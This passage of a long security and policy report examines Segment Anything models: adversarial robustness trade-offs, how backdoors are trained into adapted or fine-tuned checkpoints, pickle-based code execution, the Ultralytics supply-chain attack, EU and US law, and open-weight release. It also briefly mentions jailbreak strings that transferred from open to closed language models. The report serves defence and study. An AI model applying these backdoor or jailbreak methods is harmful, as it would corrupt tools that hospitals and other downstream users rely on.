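Apart from any legal duties, there is a practical case for making the base model robust. Meta would pay for the training once, and everyone who adapts SAM could benefit, including small laboratories that can't afford adversarial training. Otherwise, each has to solve the same problem separately, and many won't. Qin and colleagues end their study of attacks on SAM by calling for robustness in base models to be given more priority.

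The argument against this is that many users would pay in accuracy for protection they don't need. A shopper who wants to see a lamp in the living room has no attacker. Long and colleagues' results on SA-1B give a rough idea of the trade. With boxes, Robust SAM lost 20.0 points on clean images, and under the strongest attack it gained 27.9. If p is the share of images that someone has attacked, the gain and loss are equal when

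20.0 × (1 − p) = 27.9 × p

This gives p = 0.42, so the average score improves only if more than 42% of images are attacked. With clicks, the loss on clean images was only 3.3 points, so the threshold is about 11%. These figures are rough because the paper doesn't state which kind of prompt it used for its scores on attacked images.

Attacks are probably far rarer than this in most products, but an average score counts every error equally. If an error on an attacked image does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold with boxes falls from 42% to 0.7%. The checkpoint could therefore suit a service that expects attacks even if it is a bad choice for the shopping tool.

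Meta could avoid imposing that choice by publishing a robust checkpoint beside the ordinary one. It already released the first SAM in three sizes, so users are used to choosing between versions. This would mainly require more computing, and nobody would have to give up accuracy. Attackers could download the robust checkpoint too, so Meta would have to test it against white-box attacks, a harder test than the one that appears to have been used for Robust SAM. People who adapt the checkpoint would also need to check that their own training hadn't undone the protection.

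## Checking the weights before building on them

The attacks so far combined sound weights with a hostile image. But anyone who downloads a SAM checkpoint also relies on the people who trained it, copied it and wrote the software that loads it. Any of them could cause harm in one of these ways:

| What is hostile | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with a backdoor | The model returns a mask the attacker chose | Whenever an image contains a certain trigger |
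| A checkpoint file with code in it | The code runs on the user's computer | When a program opens the file |
| An altered software package | The code runs on the user's computer | When the user installs or runs the package |

A backdoor only changes the masks. Hostile code can steal scans or passwords, even if every weight is exactly as Meta trained it.

### Training a backdoor into an adapted SAM

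To train a backdoor, an attacker adds altered examples to the training data. Write T(x) for an image with the trigger added, y for the correct mask and y* for the mask the attacker wants:

choose the weights to minimize [ average L( f(x), y ) on clean images ] + [ average L( f(T(x)), y* ) on triggered images ]

The first part keeps the model accurate on ordinary images, so that users notice nothing. The second teaches it to respond to the trigger.

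*BadSAM* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a two-page student abstract, did this with the smallest SAM. The researchers added adapters to find camouflaged animals in the CAMO dataset. In 10% of the training images, they pasted a Hello Kitty-style icon into the lower right corner, at 15% of the image's width and height, and replaced the correct mask with one covering only the icon. They then trained the adapters and the decoder.

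| Model and test images | S-measure | Mean error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter without a backdoor, clean images | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| BadSAM, clean images | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| BadSAM, images with the icon | 0.92 | 0.01 |

The two models perform almost the same on clean images, so a user would have little reason to suspect BadSAM. The last row appears to measure agreement with the attacker's mask, so a high score means the attack worked. Guan and colleagues don't give a success rate or report how the model without a backdoor handles images with the icon. That model might also outline a Hello Kitty in a forest, since it isn't camouflaged, so the backdoor may not fully explain the 0.92.

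The attacker must control the training images, their masks and the training itself, and must know what the model is for. They must then persuade someone to download the model and, later, get the trigger into an image. But they need no gradient and no control over exact pixel values. If an online marketplace built its checks on such a model, a seller could add the trigger by putting a sticker on a rifle before photographing it.

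An attacker may not need to train the model. In *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the attacker only alters part of a dataset that the victim trains on, so a developer could start from Meta's genuine weights and unknowingly install the backdoor. The attack, BADSEG, distorted, erased or invented masks in about 91% of attempts on photographs of chemistry equipment. The target model was probably SAM 2, because the paper calls it SAM but cites the SAM 2 paper. The results for this model don't include its accuracy on clean images.

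### SAM 2 needs a two-stage attack

Adding altered examples to the training data was not enough to backdoor SAM 2's video tracking. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, tried four standard methods, and each succeeded on less than 5% of frames. The encoder still processed frames with and without the trigger in similar ways, and the prompt still directed the decoder towards the real object.

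Their own method, BadVSFM, trains the two parts separately. With E₀ for a clean encoder and t for an image the attacker picks, the first stage trains the encoder E to

make E(T(x)) close to E₀(t), and keep E(x) close to E₀(x)

Every triggered frame then produces roughly the same features, whatever it shows. The second stage trains the decoder to return an empty mask for those features, regardless of the prompt. The whole process took 167 minutes on a server with eight graphics cards, compared with 98 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning.

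The table shows results on DAVIS, a set of everyday videos, with a small coloured square as the trigger and 5% of the training data altered. Each cell gives mIoU on clean video, then the share of triggered frames with an empty mask:

| Model | Clicks | Boxes | Masks as prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a backdoor | 0.642 / 2.1% | 0.902 / 0% | 0.909 / 0% |
| With the backdoor | 0.556 / 93.0% | 0.852 / 92.2% | 0.895 / 48.3% |
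| With the backdoor, after clean fine-tuning | 0.784 / 97.8% | 0.804 / 98.4% | 0.885 / 44.1% |

Zhang, Sun and colleagues say that BadVSFM largely preserves clean performance, but they mostly compare it with other backdoored models. With click prompts, the score that combines overlap and outline accuracy fell from 0.526 for the model without a backdoor to 0.377 for the one with BadVSFM. A user who compared the checkpoint with Meta's own might notice a loss that large.

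Fine-tuning can hide this clue. The last row shows the model after ten passes through a tenth of the clean training data. Its mIoU with clicks is higher than that of the model without a backdoor, and the backdoor works slightly better than before. A developer should therefore measure a downloaded checkpoint before training it further.

The trigger can also be an ordinary object such as a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball, with which the attack succeeded on 91% to 94% of frames. The researchers inserted these objects digitally, so it is less certain how well real ones would work. They also put the backdoor into four variants of SAM 2, including the medical models MedSAM2 and BioSAM2, but tested even the medical models on everyday videos.

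### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning sometimes removes part of a backdoor. Zhang, Tian and colleagues backdoored ordinary segmentation models for street scenes so that they labelled cars with the trigger as road. The attack succeeded 94% of the time before fine-tuning, 91% after fine-tuning on 1% of the clean data, and 53% after fine-tuning on 10%.

An attacker can improve these odds by choosing where to put the backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes an attack on base models for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. The attack finds the parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes and trains the backdoor into only those. After users fine-tuned on clean data, the attack still succeeded 79.8% of the time on real-world robot tasks, compared with 36.6% for an earlier method.

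The image encoder is the obvious place to look for a backdoor in an adapted SAM, because LoRA and adapters leave its original weights fixed. If a backdoored encoder produces the same features for every triggered image, even a new decoder lacks the information to outline the right object. The mask would be wrong, though not necessarily empty. In one BadVSFM test with click prompts, training only the encoder emptied 94.4% of the masks. However, none of these studies tested a backdoored encoder with a decoder trained from scratch or with newly added LoRA matrices.

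An attacker can even make a backdoor that does nothing until the victim fine-tunes the model. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026). Their attacker collects data similar to the victim's, fine-tunes several copies of the public model on it, and searches for a trigger that works on all of them. The attacker then trains the model on both the real task and the trigger, and finally trains it to stop responding to the trigger.

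For a network that classifies satellite images, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time before this last step and 0.01% after it. After the victim fine-tuned every weight on clean data, the trigger worked 87.1% of the time. In a single run with LoRA on a smaller network, it worked 55.0% of the time.

The attacker has to guess the victim's task fairly well. A backdoor prepared with photographs of house numbers worked only 0.04% of the time after the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits. But for SAM, tasks such as segmenting tumours in CT scans or roads in satellite images would not be hard to guess. Jin and colleagues did not test segmentation, and none of these backdoor studies covers SAM 3.

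### Why opening a checkpoint can run code

Older PyTorch checkpoints, usually with names ending in .pt or .pth, use a Python format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and an instruction can call a named function with given arguments. In a normal checkpoint, that function rebuilds an array of weights, but an attacker can instead name a function that runs a system command. The command runs while the file loads, before the model processes any images.

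The safetensors format prevents this because it has no instruction for calling a function. A file starts with the length of its header. The header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the arrays' numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. That program could still have a bug, and a Python script that comes with the weights can still run any code.

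Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default blocks arbitrary function calls when loading a pickle file. This protects most people who install SAM 3, because the installation notes in *SAM3 (Segment Anything Model 3) implementation* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues) require PyTorch 2.7 or later. However, a program can turn the restriction off, and many projects built on the first SAM still use older versions of PyTorch. In versions up to 2.5.1, a flaw let a crafted file run code even with the restriction on.

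Neither safetensors nor PyTorch's restriction stops a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

### The Ultralytics compromise

Ultralytics publishes a Python package for computer vision whose documentation explains how to run SAM 3. In December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions of the package on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* reports that the package had almost 60 million downloads and that the altered code fetched a cryptocurrency miner.

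PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how the attacker released the malicious versions. Ultralytics built its releases automatically on GitHub, and the attacker tampered with a cache of files that the build process reused. The first two versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, therefore came from the company's real build process. For the next two, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, the attacker uploaded files directly with an old access token that nobody had revoked.

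PyPI can attach an attestation to a package, a signed record of which repository and build process produced it. The first two versions had valid attestations because the recorded repository and build process did produce them. The last two had none, so a check for attestations would have caught only those.

According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), version 8.3.41 was available for about 12 hours, 8.3.42 for one hour and 8.3.45 for about eight. PyPI had removed all four affected versions within a week of the first upload. Waiting a week before installing new releases would have avoided them, but it also delays urgent security fixes.

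Some victims may not have known that they used Ultralytics. ComfyUI, a program for building image-processing workflows, does not need the package, but some of its most popular add-ons do. ComfyUI's developers warned that installing one of those add-ons on Mac or Linux could have brought in a bad version.

A similar attack hit LiteLLM, a package for connecting to language models, in March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says two malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, and traces them to a tool the project used to scan its code for security problems. People who ran the official container, a ready-made installation that fixes the version of every package, were not affected.

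In both cases the attackers targeted the software, and neither account mentions altered model weights. The backdoor studies are all laboratory work, and none reports a backdoored SAM found in use.

### Copies, conversions and variants

Meta requires users to request access to SAM 3's weights on its Hugging Face page. Ultralytics downloads the weights of its other models automatically, but users have to download SAM 3's themselves. Some people will find it easier to use a copy hosted elsewhere.

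Copies are easy to find. An account called 1038lab hosts a version of SAM 3 in safetensors format and uses it in a ComfyUI add-on. A personal account hosts SAM 3.1's checkpoints, downloaded eight times in a month, under a description that reads like Meta's. The "sam3" package on PyPI reproduces Meta's notes and list of authors, but the instructions in those notes are to install the code from GitHub. Whoever uploaded the package did not use PyPI's system for linking it to its source repository. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with any of these copies, but a familiar description does not prove that a copy is genuine, because anyone can reproduce the text.

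The 1038lab copy is in a safer format than Meta's .pt file but comes from a less certain source. The best solution is to download Meta's file and convert it to the safer format, with PyTorch's restriction enabled and on a computer that holds nothing sensitive.

Conversion changes the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, even if every weight stays the same. To check a converted copy, a developer has to compare the weights themselves:

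largest | W_copy − W_Meta | over all weights = 0

If the copy stores its numbers with less precision, the developer should round Meta's weights in the same way before comparing.

The same comparison can test the maker's claims about an adapted model. If they say they froze the encoder, its weights should match Meta's exactly. If they merged LoRA matrices of rank 16 into the weights, as Feyn did for MultiMatte, W′ − W should have a rank of at most 16 in every layer, apart from rounding errors. A larger rank would mean something else changed too. Passing the test doesn't prove the model is safe. BadSAM's encoder would match Meta's exactly, because its backdoor is in the adapters and the decoder.

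### What each check can miss

| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download from the original publisher | Copies that someone else altered | A stolen publisher account, or a publisher who planted the backdoor |
| Compare the SHA-256 hash with a trusted one | A damaged or swapped file | A file that was already bad when the publisher computed the hash |
| Use safetensors | Code inside the weights file | Backdoors, and code in accompanying scripts |
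| Pin exact versions and hashes | Later changes to weights or packages | A version that was bad from the start |
| Record the source of every file and dataset | Which products are affected, once someone reports a problem | Any problem that nobody has reported |
| Test for triggers | Simple triggers that resemble the ones tested | Rare, conditional or dormant triggers |

A hash is most useful when it comes from somewhere other than the download page, since an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the hash beside it. Version pinning has to include indirect dependencies, because pinning only the direct ones would have missed Ultralytics when it was installed through a ComfyUI add-on.

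The record should cover every step in the chain, noting who made each file, where it came from, its hash and the data used for training. A hospital that adapts MedSAM2, for example, relies on Meta, the developers of MedSAM2 and anyone who converted the file in between.

### Testing for a trigger nobody has described

Trigger tests are the weakest step. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method, searches for the smallest pattern that pushes a classifier's answers towards a single class. Jin and colleagues tried it on five fine-tuned models with their backdoor. It flagged one, and the true target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. Another method, DECREE, flagged none. CLIP-Inspector, designed for the image and text model CLIP, detected all five backdoored CLIP models and mostly repaired them, but these studies include no equivalent for SAM.

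Methods that look for suspicious images instead of suspicious models did no better on segmentation. In tests by Zhang, Tian and colleagues, three of these methods performed close to chance against nearly every attack.

Universal perturbations work on SAM as Meta released it, so a search for a pattern that ruins many masks will find one even in a sound model. A more useful test is whether the suspect model fails with a much smaller or fainter pattern than Meta's does.

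An easier test is to paste stickers, logos and common objects into a few hundred images, away from the object of interest, and run both models. If a small square in the corner makes only the downloaded model miss a cyclist on the other side of the image, the developer has good reason to reject it. The developer should repeat the test after fine-tuning, because a dormant backdoor may become active only then.

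This test will still miss many triggers, because even a solid square can have any of 16.8 million colours. Zhang, Tian and colleagues also built a backdoor that makes the model label a car as road only if the car is red and carries the trigger, and it succeeded about 90% of the time. A test that pasted the correct trigger onto blue cars would not detect this backdoor.

If a test finds a backdoor, repair is a poor option. The BadVSFM attack was still at least 91% successful with click prompts after up to 30 channels were removed from the model's last convolutional layer. Jin and colleagues pruned a fine-tuned model until the trigger worked only 20% of the time, but this also cut the model's accuracy from 93% to 62%. When they retrained it to recover the accuracy, the trigger's success rate rose to 48%. It is safer to delete the file and start again from Meta's weights.

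### How closed models compare

With a closed model, users send images to a provider's server and never receive the weights, so a malicious checkpoint can't run code on their computers. The provider's software package still could. If the provider finds a backdoor, it can replace the model for everyone at once.

But users have to trust the provider almost completely. They can't compare weights, search for triggers with gradients or confirm that today's model is the one they tested last month. If an intruder alters the provider's copy, every customer gets the altered model.

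Open weights allow all of these checks. A hospital can test one file, record its hash and use exactly that file for years. But nobody can recall a bad copy. Hugging Face can delete a page, as PyPI deleted the four Ultralytics versions, but the files stay on the computers of everyone who downloaded them. A backdoor may also persist in models that others built from the file, which have different names and hashes. The developers of those models can find out whether they are affected only if they recorded which file they started from.

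## Who is responsible for the security of an adapted model

The company that adapts SAM and sells the adapted model is mostly responsible for its security. SAM's licences put the risk on the user, and European and US law place most duties on whoever sells the finished product. Meta has few duties, and for SAM 3 those duties depend on unsettled legal questions.

### Two licences

Meta released the first SAM and SAM 2 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Meta (2023) announced this licence for the first model, and Ecosyste.ms lists it for both code repositories. SAM 3 is covered by Meta's *SAM License* (2025), dated 19 November 2025.

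| | Apache 2.0 | SAM License |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | None |
| Military use | Allowed | Barred |
| Reverse engineering | Allowed | Barred |
| Terms for sharing a modified version | The developer's own, with the original notices kept | The SAM License |
| Claims by third parties | The user covers Meta only for extra promises the user made | The user covers Meta for any claim over their use |

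The last row could matter a lot to a small firm. If a patient sued Meta over a tumour that a SAM 3 tool missed, the licence would require the firm that sold the tool to cover Meta's losses. The licence can't stop the patient from suing, because the patient never agreed to it.

A firm that installs a model adapted from SAM 3 on a hospital's computers must also give the hospital the SAM License. It is less clear whether this applies if the model stays on the firm's server and the hospital receives only masks. The licence's disclaimers protect Meta, so they don't release the firm from its own legal duties.

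### What the reverse-engineering clause could mean for researchers

Meta forbids users of SAM 3 to "reverse engineer, decompile or discover the underlying components" of what it supplies. The rule is odd for open weights, since Meta already publishes the code, the weights and a paper describing each part.

On a narrow reading, the clause covers only what Meta has withheld, such as training images that someone might try to reconstruct from the weights. Computing a gradient through published weights reveals nothing that Meta withheld, so attacks like AdvPCS would be allowed. Other parts of the licence support this reading. The licence lets users modify the model, which is hard to do without studying its internals. It also requires anyone who publishes research on SAM 3 to acknowledge the model, so Meta evidently expects such research.

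On a broad reading, "discover" could include any study of how the model's layers produce a mask, which is much of what security researchers do. Meta could then end a researcher's licence and require them to delete the weights. The licence has no exception for good-faith security research, and a small laboratory might avoid SAM 3 rather than pay a lawyer to interpret the clause. EU law may require firms to test for the weaknesses that the clause would stop them from studying.

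European copyright law lets lawful users study and test how a computer program works, even if their contract forbids it. Whether model weights count as a computer program is unsettled. Meta could remove most of the doubt by adding one sentence that permits security testing.

None of this does much to stop an attacker. The licence does not specifically ban attacking other people's models, though it requires users to obey the law. An attacker who breaks its terms can lose the right to use SAM 3, but Meta would first have to identify them. Someone who runs UMI-GRAT at home sends nothing to Meta, and can avoid the download form by using an unofficial copy of the weights. The terms have more force against companies that Meta can easily identify, such as an arms maker that wants to put SAM 3 in a product.

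### The EU's rule on adversarial examples

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is the most direct legal rule on the attacks described here. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to "alter their use, outputs or performance". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against altered training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. SAM's encoder is a pre-trained component, so the article covers a backdoored checkpoint as well as an altered image.

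Article 15 sets no perturbation budget or minimum score, and only requires security measures to suit the circumstances and the risks. A firm could therefore argue that signed scans and a closed network are enough for a hospital tool, even if UMI-GRAT would ruin the tool's masks in a laboratory test, but a service that accepts files from strangers couldn't make that argument.

The disclosure rules are more specific. They require the instructions for a high-risk system to give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the maker tested, and any known circumstances that could lower them. A firm whose tool's Dice score fell from 86 to 34 in a transfer test would find it hard to justify omitting the result.

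These duties have not started yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

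Article 15 doesn't apply to the online marketplace, because finding banned goods in sellers' photographs is not a listed high-risk use. The Act classifies systems by the harm they could do, so it makes no difference that the marketplace is much easier to attack than the hospital.

### Whether SAM is a general-purpose model

Meta would have more duties if SAM counted as a general-purpose AI model, the EU AI Act's term for a model that can do a wide range of tasks. Makers of such models normally have to document them, give information about them to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

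The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a two-part test. The model must have taken more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and it must generate language, or generate images or video from text. One way to estimate the operations is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of processors, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each processor and U the share of that speed actually used. Ravi and colleagues trained SAM 2 on 256 A100 processors for 108 hours, or 388,800 seconds. With the Commission's example values of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 50% use, this gives

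256 × 388,800 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.5 × 10²²

SAM 2 is therefore at about a seventh of the threshold. For SAM 3, Carion and colleagues used about 172,000 processor-hours on A100s and 86,000 on the faster H200s. The same method gives about 2.5 × 10²³, over the threshold. The estimate would fall below it only if the processors ran at less than about 20% of their peak speed.

The second part of the test is harder to apply because SAM 3 accepts text but returns masks. A mask is a kind of image, but not the kind people usually mean by "text-to-image".

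The Commission gives the example of a model that increases the resolution of images and was trained with 10²⁴ operations. It treats the model as meeting the test but concludes that it isn't general-purpose, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Outlining objects is useful in medicine, mapping and robotics, as increasing image resolution is, but it seems similarly narrow. SAM 3 is therefore probably not a general-purpose model. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

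Even if SAM 3 did qualify, a firm that fine-tuned it would almost certainly not take on Meta's duties for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the firm would take them on only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For SAM 3, that much compute would take one A100 about 17 years.

### A firm that sells a tumour-outlining tool

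If a firm adapts SAM 3 to outline tumours and sells the tool to hospitals in the EU, the tool would normally be high-risk under the AI Act, because medical-device law usually requires an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The law firm Taylor Wessing says that only devices that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as some in the lowest risk class, might not count as high-risk.

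Once the AI Act's duties apply, the work would divide roughly like this:

| | Meta | The firm | The hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Possibly a written agreement with the firm | Test the tool, document it, get it assessed and write the instructions | Follow the instructions and assign trained staff to oversee the tool |
| During use | No clear duty | Monitor how the tool performs | Monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months |
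| If the tool proves unsafe | No clear duty | Fix, disable or recall it, and tell the hospitals | Stop using it, and tell the firm and the authorities |

The hospital also has to make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and representative for the tool's use. This rule doesn't mention tampering, so securing the path from scanner to tool depends more on the firm's instructions and on other laws, such as the EU's network security rules for larger healthcare providers.

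If the hospital itself adapts SAM, it takes on the firm's responsibilities as well as its own. It is less clear whether its tool then counts as high-risk, because hospitals can use some devices they make themselves without the usual outside assessment.

Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs. Suppliers are exempt if they offer the model to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless it is a general-purpose model. If the firm had used SAM 2, Meta would probably owe it nothing under this article, because SAM 2's Apache 2.0 licence is free and open-source.

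SAM 3 may not qualify for the exemption. The AboutCode project's licence database classes the SAM License as "Proprietary Free", meaning it costs nothing but isn't open source. The Commission's guidelines, written for general-purpose models, suggest how a regulator might decide. They allow proportionate limits on dangerous uses, so the licence's ban on military use might be acceptable. Its ban on reverse engineering is harder to defend as a safety measure.

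SAM 3's download form could also count against it. The Commission accepts identity checks, but it treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the data is used only for the model's security.

If the exemption doesn't apply, Meta might need an adequate agreement with every firm that puts SAM 3 into a high-risk product. The SAM License is a written agreement, but Meta promises no support in it. Meta could reply that it doesn't "supply" a model to a company that simply downloads it. Since the 2026 amendment, a breach of this article can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

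If the firm starts selling the tool in 2027, Article 15 will apply to it only if its design changes significantly on or after 2 August 2028. Tools intended for public authorities, which may include those sold to public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

This gives the firm an incentive to leave a vulnerable encoder in place, because replacing it could count as a significant change and trigger all the new duties. Existing medical-device law requires makers to consider information security, so the firm can't ignore the problem, but that law doesn't mention adversarial examples.

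The medical-device industry wanted to be regulated only under its own safety law, but MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records that the industry lost this argument in May 2026. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess medical devices, expects a single assessment under both that law and the AI Act.

The details could still change. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit where device law already gives equal protection, and Article 15 may be one of them. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further, leaving the AI Act with only a limited role for medical devices, according to Osborne Clarke.

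New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a security weakness made the tool defective and a patient was harmed as a result, the patient could claim against the firm, and the firm couldn't use a contract to exclude that claim. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, unless the component is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Whether SAM 3 fits that exception is also an open question. The patient would have to show that the defect caused the harm, which could be difficult if a doctor had looked at the same scan.

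### US rules and official guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate the tool as a medical device, and the duties again fall mainly on the firm. Since 2023, makers of new devices that can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, including a way to handle reports from outsiders. They must also list the device's software components, including open-source ones. The law doesn't mention model weights, so a firm might list PyTorch and leave out the SAM checkpoint.

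The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices addresses attacks more directly, listing data poisoning and model evasion (another name for adversarial examples) among the threats that makers should consider. The FDA can also approve planned changes to a device in advance, so a maker could retrain its model against new attacks without a new application each time, as long as it stays within the approved plan.

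The US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, covers transfer attacks, and describes the limits of existing defences. A firm could use it as a checklist of threats, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum level of security.

In November 2023, agencies in the US and other countries endorsed guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that ask suppliers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. Under the guidelines, a supplier that can't remove a risk should tell those users about it and advise them on using the component safely. The SAM License takes nearly the opposite approach, which Meta is free to do because the guidelines are not law.

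### Reporting a weakness to everyone who built on SAM

Suppose a researcher finds a faint pattern that breaks almost every model with SAM 3's encoder. No single channel would reach everyone who needs to know. The researcher can tell Meta or publish a paper, but after that the news would travel by several incomplete routes:

- **Meta's download records.** Meta could write to the people who requested SAM 3, but the licence doesn't require it to. The records leave out anyone who used an unofficial copy.
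- **Hugging Face.** The site lists public models whose makers name SAM 3 or SAM 3.1 as their base. Private models don't appear there.
- **The CVE list.** This public catalogue gives each known software flaw a number, and security tools use it to warn people who run an affected version. It suits a bug in the code that loads a checkpoint. It suits the researcher's pattern less well, because the weakness is in the weights themselves and there may be no corrected version to install.
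- **Product safety rules.** Under the AI Act, the firm would have to warn its own hospitals if it found that the tool no longer met the requirements. Another firm that used the same encoder might hear nothing.

When someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the Act requires the original provider to tell them about the system's known limitations and failure modes. But this rule covers AI systems, and SAM on its own is arguably only a model. A provider can also avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

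From December 2027, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require makers of many digital products to report weaknesses they find in a component to whoever maintains it. The Act excludes medical devices. It also wouldn't ensure that a weakness reported to Meta was passed on to other firms that use SAM.

A warning that reached everyone would reach attackers too. With ordinary software, a researcher usually tells the maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing. If Meta released a corrected checkpoint, every firm would still have to adapt and test it again, and a medical firm might need a new assessment. An attacker could use the pattern the day it was published. But keeping the pattern secret isn't safe either, because anyone with the public weights could find it.

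A better system could use existing tools. Each firm would record the hash of the checkpoint it started from, and Meta would publish warnings listing the affected hashes, so that software could match the two automatically. CycloneDX, a common format for listing a product's components, already has fields for machine-learning models. A firm could start keeping these records today, but software would have nothing to match them against until Meta or someone else began publishing warnings.

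## Should models like SAM be released openly?

Meta can't take SAM's weights back, so this question matters mainly for future versions of SAM and for similar models from other developers. Most writing on open weights is about language models and image generators. These can do harm in ways that a model for outlining objects can't, so only some of the arguments apply to SAM.

### The case for holding some models back

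In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that open-source software has usually done more good than harm, but argue that some AI models may soon be an exception because they could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safety filters, train the model for harmful tasks and ignore any later fix.

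With ordinary software, publishing the code tends to help defenders. A patch is usually quick to write and reaches most computers through automatic updates. Seger and colleagues expect open AI models to favour attackers more, and use five questions from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe to explain why. For attacks on models adapted from SAM, the answers mostly favour the attacker:

| Question | Answer for SAM |
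|---|---|
| Would attackers have the information anyway? | Not the exact weights, if Meta had kept them private |
| Can attackers use it? | Yes, public code can alter an image in under a second |
| Will more people work on defences? | Yes, several university groups already do |
| Do good fixes exist? | Those tested so far cost accuracy or stop only some attacks |
| Do fixes reach users? | Slowly, because each developer has to adapt and test a new checkpoint |

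Seger and colleagues also describe an attack on language models that resembles the transfer attacks on SAM. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. The method also worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. Releasing one model's weights can therefore expose other models to attack, even if their weights are private.

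Much of the case for withholding models concerns harms that future models might cause. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. Private weights can also leak. Meta first gave the weights of LLaMA, an early language model, only to selected researchers, but the weights were on the public internet a week later. SAM 3 would be easy to leak too, since its 848 million weights, at four bytes each, take up only about 3.4 gigabytes.

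Closed models can fail even if their weights stay private. The International AI Safety Report (2025) estimated in a November 2025 update that a sophisticated attacker given ten attempts gets past a model's safeguards about half the time. If the attempts are independent, each one succeeds about 7% of the time.

### Counting only the added harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask how much harm open release adds to what people could already do with closed models, older software or a web search. This added harm is the marginal risk. Suppose 60 altered photographs of banned goods get past a marketplace's model each day, and 15 would have got past it without SAM's public weights. The marginal risk is then 45 photographs a day, not 60. (These numbers are invented.)

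Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the open model.
3. Describe the defences that exist without it.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven misuse studies against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders can use the new ones too. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image generators had already caused documented harm and people could easily get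 around any built-in limits.

One weakness of the framework is that its answer depends on what a release is compared with. SAM 3.1 adds little to what an attacker could do with SAM 3, and SAM 3 adds less if SAM 2 and a separate text-based detector are already public. Every release in a series could pass the test even if the whole series added a lot of risk. Comparing each version with a world that has no public SAM would avoid this. Kapoor and colleagues also say that the framework isn't enough to decide on a release, because it doesn't weigh the benefits and can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

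The US government took a similar approach in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report on open weights. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency compared benefits such as innovation and reproducible research with the specific risks of open weights, and concluded that the government should not restrict their availability. In its fact sheet (2024), NTIA calls for monitoring instead.

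The evidence behind that conclusion was thin, as the agency acknowledged. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its view that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with what was already available. Critics could also argue that monitoring is a poor substitute for caution when nobody can withdraw a released model that turns out to be dangerous.

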